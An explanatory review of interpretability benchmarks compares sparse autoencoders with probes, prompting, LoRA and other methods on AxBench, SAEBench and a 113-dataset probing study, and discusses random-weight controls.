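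Stanford NLP also compared other methods with the SAE concept by concept. ReFT-r1 beat the SAE 81.8 per cent of the time, and DiffMean beat it 58.7 per cent of the time. DiffMean's average score was 45 per cent higher than the SAE's, but both methods failed on most answers, so their scores differed little for many concepts.

The fine-tuning scores also depend on the methods' settings, which Stanford NLP tuned on only ten concepts. Later researchers retuned LoRA, so its row is best read as the score for one choice of settings.

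### Detection and the bag-of-words score

The detection scores are much closer together. Stanford NLP's leaderboard gives these AUROCs, averaged over the four sites:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 |
| Prompting | 0.929 |
| SAE-A | 0.917 |
| Bag-of-words | 0.914 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 |
| LAT | 0.712 |
| SAE | 0.695 |
| PCA | 0.652 |

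Here prompting means asking a language model whether the concept is present in the text.

The bag-of-words classifier doesn't use the model at all, yet its AUROC is only 0.028 below that of DiffMean, which reads the model's activations. DiffMean therefore makes about a third fewer ranking errors. This gain is real but small for a benchmark meant to compare ways of looking inside a model. If a paper reported an AUROC of 0.92 for a new detector and omitted the bag-of-words row, the score would look like strong evidence that the detector had found the concept in the activations.

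Stanford NLP attributed the high bag-of-words score to statistical biases in the data, and the way they made the examples suggests several. They prompted GPT-4o-mini to include the concept, and the easiest way to do that is to use its most typical words. Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, so a classifier can partly separate the classes by recognising the two models' styles. The classes can also differ in genre. GPT-4o-mini sorted each concept into text, code or mathematics and wrote positives only in that genre, while about 70 per cent of the negatives are text. For a programming concept, a classifier that merely recognises code would separate most of the positives from most of the negatives.

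The hard negatives should work against all three shortcuts, because GPT-4o-mini also wrote them and they contain words related to the concept. Bag-of-words still did well on a test set that included them. People who write about a concept unprompted may mention it less directly, so both the scores and the ranking could differ on natural text.

The two SAE rows differ because the methods choose latents differently. The SAE method uses the latent whose label names the concept and scores 0.695. SAE-A searches the same SAE for the latent that best separates the training examples and scores 0.917. For many concepts, then, the SAE did contain a good detector, but a different latent had the matching label. The same search didn't help with steering. On Gemma-2-9B, SAE-A scored 0.186 and 0.143, almost the same as the plain SAE, so a latent that responds to a concept often fails to make the model produce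 it.

### Whether the test was fair to sparse autoencoders

Taking the concepts from the SAEs' own labels seems to favor SAEs, because every concept should have a matching latent, but it can also put them at a disadvantage. The labels describe texts that activate a latent, and Stanford NLP acknowledged that they are skewed towards token-level concepts. If a label is wrong, the SAE baseline steers with a latent for something else and will usually score 0. Prompting, LoRA and DiffMean start from the label itself, so a wrong label does not lower their scores.

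The judge may add to the SAEs' disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and the steering prompts and also rated the answers, so the trained and prompted methods work from the judge's own version of each concept. An SAE latent may represent a neighbouring idea that a person would accept but the judge would not. Jørgensen and Hansen found several answers that suggest this. The model wrote about a horse when a latent labelled "cavalry" was turned up, and it wrote a code comment in Spanish when one labelled "spain" was turned up. Both answers got 0 for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students gave some higher ratings than the judge, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured particular steering methods.

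The other methods also had labelled examples that the SAE lacked. This matters less than it might seem, because the examples for each concept cost under a cent and SAE-A, which used them, steered no better than the SAE.

### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argued that the steering in AxBench used the wrong kind of latent. The paper distinguished input features, which respond to particular tokens in the text, from output features, which make the model write particular tokens. In Gemma 2, latents in early layers tend to be input features, latents in late layers tend to be output features, and few latents are both.

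An input feature from layer 8 responds to the word "primary". Turning it up slightly did nothing, and turning it up a lot made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if it were continuing from the word "primary". An output feature from layer 22 promotes the word "hair". At a suitable strength, it made the model continue "She saw a" as a coherent sentence about a girl in a crowd with messy hair.

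Their output score measures this effect without any examples of the concept. They multiply the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn activations into token predictions, a technique called the logit lens, and keep the 20 tokens that the latent promotes most. They then give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", with and without the latent strongly turned up. Each time, they take whichever of the 20 tokens the model ranks highest as its next word and compute

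P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

where r is the token's rank, p its probability and |V| the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the latent turned up minus P without it. Computing it takes about six seconds per latent.

They tested this on AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2-9B, discarding latents whose output score was below a threshold. With the strictest threshold, 0.1, the average steering score was 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, roughly triple the 0.191 and 0.140 that AxBench had reported. At layer 31, the filtered SAE also beat ReFT-r1's published score of 0.401.

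Much of that increase did not come from the filter. When Arad and colleagues kept all the latents, they got 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31. Filtering raised those averages by 86 per cent and 21 per cent respectively. They suggested that the higher starting point might come from different instructions or from an unstable judge. They had taken most instructions from other datasets and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini.

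Arad and colleagues also averaged in a different order from AxBench, which can raise a score but never lower it. AxBench computes the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each answer and then averages over answers. Arad and colleagues first averaged each rating over a concept's five test answers and then took the harmonic mean. For example, one fluent answer might be full of the concept but ignore the request, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2 for concept, instruction and fluency, while another does the reverse, with 0, 2 and 2. AxBench's method gives both answers 0, so the average is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2, although neither answer both expressed the concept and followed the instruction. Arad and colleagues copied the scores for ReFT-r1, LoRA and the other methods from the AxBench paper, so the change in order could not have raised those scores.

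The filter removes concepts as well as latents, because a concept whose latent fails the threshold gets no replacement latent and drops out of the average. In a separate test on latents from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 already removed about 60 per cent of them. The copied scores for the other methods still cover all the concepts, including any that are hard for every method. Arad and colleagues showed that many SAE latents steer poorly for a reason that can be measured in advance. Their comparison with ReFT-r1 and LoRA is much weaker, because they didn't run either method under their own conditions or on the concepts that survived the filter.

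Stanford NLP nevertheless added the filtered SAE to the steering leaderboard, with an average of 0.508 over the two Gemma-2-9B sites. Most of the other rows average all four sites. ReFT-r1 averages 0.516 on the same two sites, so it ranks higher either way, but the table also doesn't show that the scores come from different judges and instructions. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained a LoRA for each concept but used shorter answers and other instructions, so it compared only the two methods it ran.

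### Labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen kept the SAEs but replaced the labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to physics, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent and post, they measured the share of tokens on which the latent was active, and counted the latent as predicting a tag when that share passed a threshold. They then matched latents to tags with a version of the F1 score, which is high only if a latent is active on most posts with the tag and few without it. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs from each forum.

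With these labels, SAE steering on Gemma-2-9B came close to the published LoRA score in several forums. They tuned the procedure on seven forums at layer 32, but the results were broadly similar at layer 17 and in the four other forums, so the improvement isn't just a product of the tuning. They also reran 100 random latents with the original labels and got low scores largely consistent with AxBench's. Because the low scores reappeared under the new conditions, their evidence about labels is stronger than Arad and colleagues' evidence about filtering.

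The comparison with LoRA is much less reliable. AxBench's LoRA score is an average over hundreds of concepts from the original label list, sampled without regard to how well LoRA could steer towards them. Jørgensen and Hansen's SAE scores come from popular topics with one- or two-word names, for which they had already found an unusually good latent, and they didn't train LoRA on those topics. They did rerun prompting, and it scored clearly higher on the new topics than on the original labels. They suggested that the model understands simpler labels better. LoRA might score higher on the new topics for the same reason, and the SAE would then no longer be close to it.

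The paper has evidence against the suspicion that easy topics explain the whole result. If the new labels had only been easier for the judge to recognise, SAE steering and prompting should have gained about equally on the concept rating, but the gap between them mostly closed. Well-chosen latents therefore put the topic into the answer nearly as well as a prompt does. SAE steering's remaining deficit must come mainly from less fluent or less relevant answers, which fits the paper's description of steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model.

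Removing the output score from their procedure made only a modest difference, so most of the gain came from better labels rather than from Arad and colleagues' filter. The procedure also failed to steer Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with a public set of SAEs for that model.

Jørgensen and Hansen claim in the paper's full title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Their scores exceed AxBench's published scores for DiffMean, though on different topics. They do not exceed prompting, and the paper acknowledges that SAE steering is "still not fully competitive with prompting". Neither reply overturns AxBench's main result for someone choosing a steering method, but together they show that AxBench's SAE scores reflect the labels as much as the SAEs.

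### Whether prompting is a fair rival

Jørgensen and Hansen say the prompting baseline "can seem unfair", because developers train these models to follow instructions. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Position*, where they say that instruction tuning teaches models to do things like include a named concept in an answer. A prompt draws on that training, while an added vector pushes the model into states that rarely or never occurred in training. The metric also favors prompting, since one of its three ratings is for relevance to the user's instruction.

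The comparison is still fair for a practical user, because deployed chatbots are instruction-tuned and a developer who wants one to mention a product has no reason to ignore the cheapest method that works. Some newer activation-based methods, such as HyperSteer and A-PSR, score above prompting on AxBench. However, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that none of those it tested got more of a concept into the answers without also causing more side effects.

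Prompting is a weaker alternative to steering when the user is working against the developer. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes RePS, a method trained to suppress concepts as well as add them, which withstood prompt-based attacks that defeated suppression by prompting. AxBench's original steering task has no attacker, so a method's resistance to such attacks doesn't affect its score. A ranking based on cooperative requests could therefore misorder methods for safety uses, where someone may try to talk the model out of its instructions.

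Steering can also test an interpretation. If a researcher thinks a latent represents baseball, and turning it up produces answers about baseball, that is evidence that she is right, even if a prompt steers the model better. She needs a control, such as turning up other latents, to show that the effect is specific to this one.

Peng and colleagues argue that AxBench leaves out what SAEs are best at. In both of its tasks, the researcher names a concept and the method acts on it. An SAE can also find concepts that nobody thought to name, such as the features of a headline that predict how many people click on it. A user can't write a prompt for a concept she hasn't thought of, and DiffMean and LoRA need examples of it. Peng and colleagues use this difference to reconcile the poor scores with more encouraging work on SAEs, and their explanation is reasonable. But it doesn't show that SAEs are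 good steering tools, and showing that they are good at discovery would take a benchmark with its own baselines, such as asking a language model to read the headlines and propose concepts.

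## Sparse autoencoder benchmarks and the comparison with probes

AxBench compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with other methods for the same tasks. Most SAE papers compare a new SAE only with older ones, and they have long done so using two metrics that need no labels.

An SAE turns an activation x into latents and rebuilds the activation from them as x̂. One number is sparsity, or L0, the average count of latents that are active on a token. The other measures how well x̂ matches x. Papers often report it as loss recovered,

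(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

where H is the model's normal error at predicting the next token, H* is its error when x̂ replaces x, and H₀ is its error when zeros replace x. If these are 2, 2.5 and 12, the SAE recovers 95 per cent of the loss.

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses, so researchers could not check latents against one and relied on sparsity and reconstruction scores instead. But an SAE can do well on both and still be useless. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme case of an SAE with unlimited latents, only one of which is active at a time. It could store a separate latent for every activation and reconstruct them all perfectly without explaining anything.

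Optimizing for sparsity can also make latents worse through a fault called feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with one latent for pigs and one for mammals should activate both on the word "pig". It can instead activate only the pig latent if that latent's direction also includes the mammal direction. The reconstruction is just as good and L0 is lower, but the "mammal" latent now activates on mammals except pigs, which will mislead a researcher who trusts its label.

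### What SAEBench measures

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to test SAEs on more than these two numbers. They released a trial version in December 2024 and a full one in March 2025, with more than 200 SAEs of seven designs: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, P-anneal and Matryoshka. The designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. TopK, for example, keeps the k largest latents and sets the others to zero. Each design comes in three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six levels of sparsity, for one middle layer of the small open model Pythia-160M and one of Gemma-2-2B. They trained all the SAEs on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in data can't explain differences in score.

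| Metric | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Web text | The share of the model's predictive ability that survives when x̂ replaces x |
| Automated interpretability | Texts that activate a latent | An LLM judge's accuracy at predicting, from its own description of the latent, which new texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as a reviewer's sentiment or a text's language | The accuracy of a probe that sees only the best 1, 2 or 5 latents |
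| Feature absorption | Vocabulary tokens and their first letters | The share of a signal such as "starts with S" that stays in its main latents |
| RAVEL | Facts about cities and Nobel laureates | How well swapping latents changes one fact and leaves the others alone |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Texts in which two labels always occur together | How far deleting a few latents stops a classifier relying on the wrong label |
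| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Texts from several classes, with a probe for each | The accuracy lost by the targeted class's probe when its latents are deleted, minus the loss for the other probes |
| Unlearning | Questions on dangerous biology and on unrelated subjects | The lowest biology accuracy reached with at least 99 per cent accuracy on the rest |

SCR starts with biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. A classifier trained on them learns a mixture of profession and gender. The suite then sets the latents most associated with gender to zero, usually 20 of them, and tests the classifier on a balanced set. The score is

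(A_after − A_before) / (A_best − A_before)

where A_best is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.74 and the best possible is 0.95, the SAE scores 0.4.

In RAVEL, the suite transfers latent values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". With a good SAE, the model's answers then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages how well the intervention changes the intended attribute and how well it preserves the others.

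For the automated interpretability score, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, is given 14 texts per latent, ten of them random. A latent is usually inactive on random text, so a judge that always predicted that the latent was inactive could be right about 71 per cent of the time.

### Better reconstruction did not mean better SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs are the clearest example. They are trained to reconstruct activations from small subsets of their latents as well as from all of them, which encourages them to keep general concepts such as "mammal" intact. With L0 between 40 and 200, they scored best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. They led by 30 to 40 per cent on some of these, including absorption and SCR. Yet they reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, so a researcher who judged by loss recovered would have rejected the design that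 scored best on most of the other metrics.

The ranking of other designs also depended on the metric. Gated SAEs recovered more loss than P-anneal ones but had more absorption. Several designs tuned for reconstruction scored similarly on the other metrics. Widening SAEs improved loss recovered and interpretability scores but worsened absorption and SCR for most designs.

The Matryoshka result was clearest in the widest SAEs and often disappeared when L0 exceeded 200. On SCR, it did not appear in Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents concepts like professions poorly. Two of the five wins were on SCR and TPP, which *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) advises against using. The more general finding, that reconstruction is a poor predictor of the other metrics, doesn't depend on SCR or TPP, because the absorption results alone contradict the reconstruction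 ranking.

In the December 2024 trial version, the old ReLU design appeared to suffer less absorption than newer ones. Before the full release, Karvonen and colleagues improved how they trained it, and it then showed the most absorption of any design. They think the earlier SAEs had looked good because many of their latents were dead, meaning they never activated. Anyone who had kept using the December scores as a fixed baseline would have drawn the opposite conclusion about ReLU.

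### What the suite compares SAEs with

SAEBench includes some methods that aren't SAEs. Its charts include results for principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most and uses each as a latent. PCA reconstructs activations perfectly, but nearly all its components are active on every token. It also has only 2,304 components for Gemma-2-2B, while the suite's SAEs have up to 65,000 latents.

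For sparse probing, the suite also uses individual channels, the separate numbers that make up an activation, as a baseline. A probe on the best channels was about 65 per cent accurate in Gemma-2-2B, and every SAE did significantly better. For interpretability, Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs with channels, PCA components and the model's own neurons, and found the SAEs clearly more interpretable. These are weak baselines. A concept usually lies along a direction that mixes many channels, so there is little reason to expect any single channel to match it. The paper calls reading channels directly "a notably weak baseline".

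RAVEL has a stronger comparison, a method trained with labels to find the directions for each attribute. It scores 0.87, but the SAEBench paper presents this as a ceiling for SAEs. SCR also uses a classifier trained on the right label as its ceiling, and the absorption metric uses a linear probe to define the activation direction for "starts with S". SAEBench therefore depends on supervised probes throughout, but it uses them to evaluate SAEs rather than as competing methods.

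The paper's main comparison omits the methods a practitioner would probably try first. For the 35 classification tasks, that method is a linear probe on the whole activation. An appendix reports 94 per cent accuracy for such a probe, but on a different model, Pythia-1B, and as background to an experiment with untrained networks. For SCR, an obvious alternative is to find the gender direction with difference-in-means and remove it. For unlearning, the alternatives include methods that retrain the model. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baselines beat SAEs on several of the tasks, and say they kept those tasks to cover a range of SAE qualities.

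Comparing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) only with each other is reasonable for a suite meant to help people build them. Suppose the best single latent for identifying hotel reviews is 78 per cent accurate in one SAE and 82 per cent accurate in another. The second SAE has isolated the concept better, and this is useful to know even if an ordinary probe reaches 93 per cent. But someone who only wants to sort reviews should use the probe, and she can't learn that from a ranking of SAEs. AxBench and the part of MIB that tests ways of decomposing activations can show when another method works better, because they compare SAEs with other methods.

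### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, asked whether SAEs help with probing. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline made the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and trained probes on the last token's activation at layer 20.

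Each SAE probe was a logistic regression fitted only to the k latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples. The probes used k = 16 and k = 128, with SAEs of three widths from Gemma Scope. Five baselines used the raw activations: logistic regression, PCA followed by regression, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees (XGBoost) and a small neural network. Each baseline was tried with ten hyperparameter settings.

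The team then imagined a practitioner who already has the five baselines and asked what she gains by adding SAE probes. She picks whichever method has the highest AUROC on validation data and uses it on the test data. If B is the set of baselines and S the set of SAE probes, the gain is

AUROC_test(best of B and S) − AUROC_test(best of B)

with "best" always decided on validation data. The gain can be negative. If an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation and 0.87 on the test, while logistic regression scores 0.90 and 0.89, she switches to the SAE probe and loses 0.02. Picking the method with the highest test score would hide such losses, because an extra option can never lower a maximum. In a blog post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team describes making this mistake. SAEs seemed to be winning on some noisy datasets, but the advantage vanished when the choice depended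 on validation scores.

With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. This was expected, since an SAE loses some of the information in an activation. The team also tested four regimes where ordinary probes struggle. They expected SAEs to do better there because a few meaningful latents might be harder to overfit than thousands of raw activation values.

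| Regime | What they changed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolkit with and without SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 per cent positive examples | Toolkit with and without SAE probes |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | Logistic regression against one SAE probe |
| Covariate shift | Test texts altered on eight tasks, for instance by translation | Logistic regression against one SAE probe |

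The last two comparisons are simpler because validation data with wrong labels, or from a different distribution, can't show which method to choose.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of the four regimes, and they often did worse than logistic regression under covariate shift. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 on French sentences because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The main results also held on Llama-3.1-8B with a different set of SAEs, though SAE probes clearly won on a few datasets there.

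The toolkit test may be slightly unfair to SAEs. It includes several SAE probes, and the more there are, the more likely it is that one scores well on validation data by luck. But SAE probes also did worse on average when the team compared them directly with logistic regression, so the test's design doesn't explain the result. The team had also used test scores to decide which SAEs to include, which if anything favoured the SAEs. In AxBench too, a linear probe detected concepts better than SAE latents did, even when the latents were chosen with labelled examples.

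This study tested scarcity by reducing the number of examples in both classes. A developer watching for rare misbehaviour would have a handful of bad examples and thousands of good ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) say in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* that earlier work did not cover this case. When they trained probes with 1 to 10 spam emails, using all 1,750 ordinary emails instead of a balanced sample raised the AUROC of their five best probes by 0.045 on average. The 113-dataset results may not apply when only the bad examples are scarce.

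### Wins that better baselines removed

An earlier study at Anthropic found SAE probes slightly ahead on one dataset. That study used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only its value at the last token. When they copied Anthropic's approach, the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2 per cent to 19.6 per cent.

The baselines, however, were still reading only the last token. The team therefore built a probe that reads the whole text. It learns one vector, q, to decide how much each token matters and another, v, to score the tokens:

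score = Σ_t softmax_t(x_t · q) · (x_t · v)

Here x_t is the activation at token t, and the softmax turns the values x_t · q into weights that sum to 1. Adding this probe to the baselines reduced the SAEs' share of wins to 8.7 per cent. More than half of the SAEs' apparent gain had come from using more of the text than the earlier baselines did.

The team also used SAEs to find faults in datasets, with a similar result. In a set of human-written and AI-written texts, the best latent responded mostly to punctuation. The team then noticed that the AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. An ordinary probe, run over millions of tokens of other text, also responded most to punctuation.

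SAEs kept an advantage in one case, on apparently mislabelled sentences in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels in a sample. Both a single SAE latent and an ordinary probe helped to expose the errors, but the latent was considerably more accurate on the sentences with apparently wrong labels, perhaps because a single latent has little capacity to learn wrong labels. The two were about equally accurate overall, so the latent must have been less accurate on the rest.

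The team writes in the blog post that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and that promising results kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong baseline. They also tested eight SAE designs released between 2023 and 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. This fits SAEBench's finding that better reconstruction brings little other improvement.

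### How the study became part of SAEBench

The 113 tasks are now a benchmark for SAEs. The *sae-probes* package runs them on any compatible SAE, and the current release of *SAE Bench* lists them as a second version of sparse probing. An earlier release, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, doesn't list them.

The package changed what the tasks usually measure. Its documentation, *SAE Probes Benchmark*, describes the most standard use as scoring an SAE with plentiful, balanced data. Scarce and imbalanced data are optional, and the documentation doesn't mention label noise or covariate shift. Users have to run the baselines on raw activations with a separate command. Without those baselines, they can compare an SAE with other SAEs but can't tell whether a probe on raw activations would have been a better choice.

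*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), for example, uses the tasks this way to compare SAEs trained at different sparsities. Testing on the larger set of tasks can still show that an improvement is smaller than it first appeared. In *Shaped SAEs* (2026), a new type of SAE beat the older ones at every setting tried on SAEBench's original 35 tasks, but beat them only marginally on the larger set of 113.

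High probing scores don't show that training an SAE achieved much. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with partly random weights scored within 3 to 8 per cent of fully trained ones when a probe could use five latents.

### The case for discovery

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority after negative results of this kind. Peng and colleagues reply, as they do to AxBench, that SAEs are best at finding concepts nobody has named. They find the probing result unsurprising, because an SAE computes its latents from the activation, so the latents can't contain more information than a probe on the activation already has.

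That argument does not explain the whole gap. A representation with less information can still help a probe if what remains is better organised, which was the reason for testing with scarce data. Kantamneni and colleagues also suggest that even a model's true features might help probes only a little. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) offers some evidence against this. On artificial data with known features, the best SAE had an F1 score of about 0.88 and logistic regression had 0.974, whereas an SAE that had recovered those features exactly would not have scored lower than logistic regression.

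Peng and colleagues' main evidence that SAEs are useful for discovery is an earlier study led by Rajiv Movva, also a lead author of their paper. The study looked for concepts that predict an outcome, such as how much attention a headline gets. Its method trains an SAE on numerical representations of the texts, selects the latents that predict the outcome, and asks a language model to describe them. The descriptions serve as hypotheses, such as that headlines about protests attract more readers. The method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than asking a language model directly, topic modelling or counting phrases did, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

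Those are the right kind of baselines for a discovery task. A hypothesis drawn from a faulty latent can also still be correct, and a researcher can test it by labelling the headlines herself. In detection, a latent that misses cases makes the detector worse. But the study is about analysing collections of text, and it doesn't show that SAEs reveal how a language model works.

Peng and colleagues cite Anthropic's research on how a model writes rhyming couplets. A tool closely related to a sparse autoencoder showed a "rabbit" feature active at the end of the first line, before the model had begun the line that would end in that word. Experiments that altered the features gave evidence that the model was planning its rhyme. A probe for "rabbit" might have found the same thing, but researchers would first have had to think of testing for that word.

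Kantamneni and colleagues partly agree. Their ordinary probes eventually exposed the same dataset faults as the SAEs, but the SAEs made the work much easier because public tools already display and describe their latents. A probe also gives only one direction, so it might miss a fault that is the second or third most important pattern in the data. The blog post suggests that SAEs might do best on a benchmark in which people must do a lot of interpretability work quickly.

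## Random features and untrained models as controls

Comparing a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a probe shows which works better, but not how much of either score depends on what the language model has learned. Suppose a probe sorts hotel reviews with 90 per cent accuracy. A researcher then replaces the model's weights with random numbers, refits the probe and gets 80 per cent. The random model has learned nothing about reviews, but it still turns different words into different activations, so the probe can learn that "filthy" is a bad sign. Most of the original accuracy therefore came from the texts and the probe. An SAE could use the same words, so comparing the two methods wouldn't reveal the problem.

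### Control tasks for probes

Hewitt and Liang proposed a control for probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their probes predicted a word's part of speech from its activation. In a control task, each distinct word gets one random label, so "walk" might count as an adverb wherever it appears. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising the label for each word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

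*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that such tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one label in the control task, so the best probe for that task simply memorises each word's label. The prompt-based probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) got 74.48 per cent of the random labels right, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the study, which contradicted the paper's other tests. The paper concluded that the probe might not be solely responsible for its high control accuracy. Activations usually identify the input word, which is enough to look up its random label.

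A control works best when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position. The real probes exceeded this control's AUROC by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so their predictions depended on more than position.

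### Random weights and saliency maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's decision. They replaced some or all of a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the maps before and after. They also compared maps from a network trained on real labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. Some methods, including guided backpropagation, failed because their maps did not depend on the weights or the training data, according to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024).

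*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the result depends on the images. In tests on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained network looked different from its maps for a random one. In a picture of a single bird, almost any map will outline the bird, so a good method can look as if it ignores the weights.

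### A synthetic test with known features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* applied the same idea to SAEs. It began with artificial activations, whose true features are known. Each activation was a 100-dimensional vector that combined about 20 of 3,200 random feature directions. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so their settings matched the data.

The study measured reconstruction by explained variance,

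1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always guessing the average activation. It measured recovery by finding the latent closest in direction to each true feature, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a good match.

When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK recovered 3. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, so the task was possible. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones.

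The result with unequal frequencies is not very surprising, because the most common 9 per cent of features in that test account for nearly 60 per cent of all feature activations, and an SAE can explain much of the variance with those alone. It can't do this when all features are equally common, so BatchTopK's three matches in that case are stronger evidence that an SAE can reconstruct activations without recovering the features behind them. The artificial activations also have far fewer dimensions than real ones. Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.02 in the 2,304 of Gemma-2-2B, so features interfere with each other more in the test than they would in that model.

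### SAEs with random parts

For real activations, the study built three controls by restricting what an SAE could learn. (It calls them "frozen" because training can't change some of their weights, not because anyone reuses an old score.)

- The frozen decoder gives each latent a random direction and keeps it there. The encoder, which decides when each latent activates, trains normally.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions, but they can move as long as their cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or more. The encoder again trains normally.
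- The frozen encoder fixes at random what each latent responds to. Training can change only the activation threshold and the decoder.

The table gives average scores over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, 160 of them active per token, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Metric | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.570 | 0.785 | 0.475 |
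| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.659 | 0.638 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.849 | 0.797 | 0.723 | 0.731 |
| RAVEL | 0.720 | 0.554 | 0.728 | 0.641 |

To measure interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described each of 200 latents and used the description to predict which of 100 texts activated it. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90, compared with 0.87 for the best control. One latent in the soft-frozen SAE responded to words expressing kindness. With the frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7.

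The abstract says that the controls "match" trained SAEs on interpretability, probing and RAVEL, but that claim uses the best control for each metric. The frozen decoder comes closest on one-latent probing and does badly on RAVEL, where the soft-frozen decoder does best. The study also compared trained SAEs with controls across three layers in two models. The gaps are often small, but the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

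### How much of a score is the method's own

A method's score can be split at the level its control reaches. If M is the method's score, C the control's and F the floor that guessing would reach, the method's own share of the gain above the floor is

(M − C) / (M − F)

For interpretability, the SAE scores 0.90 (M) and the control scores 0.87 (C). The floor (F) is 0.5, because half the texts activate the latent. The SAE therefore gains 0.40 over the floor and the control gains 0.37. The difference of 0.03, or 7.5 per cent of the SAE's gain, is the share attributable to what the control could not learn. The study doesn't calculate this share, and its main text gives the control's score as 0.88, which would lower the share to 5 per cent.

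The share depends on the floor as well as the scores. In SAEBench's own interpretability test, a judge can score about 0.71 by always answering that the latent is inactive. If the SAE and the control scored 0.90 and 0.87 there too, the SAE's lead over the control would be 16 per cent of its lead over that floor. The share also understates improvements near the top of a scale. A rise from 0.87 to 0.90 cuts the judge's error rate from 13 to 10 per cent, a drop of nearly a quarter.

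On one-latent probing, the trained SAE scores 0.221 above the floor and 0.029 above the frozen decoder, so 13 per cent of its gain over the floor is beyond what the frozen decoder achieves. But the trained SAE's score has a standard deviation of 0.026 across the three runs, so the true share could be close to zero or about twice as large.

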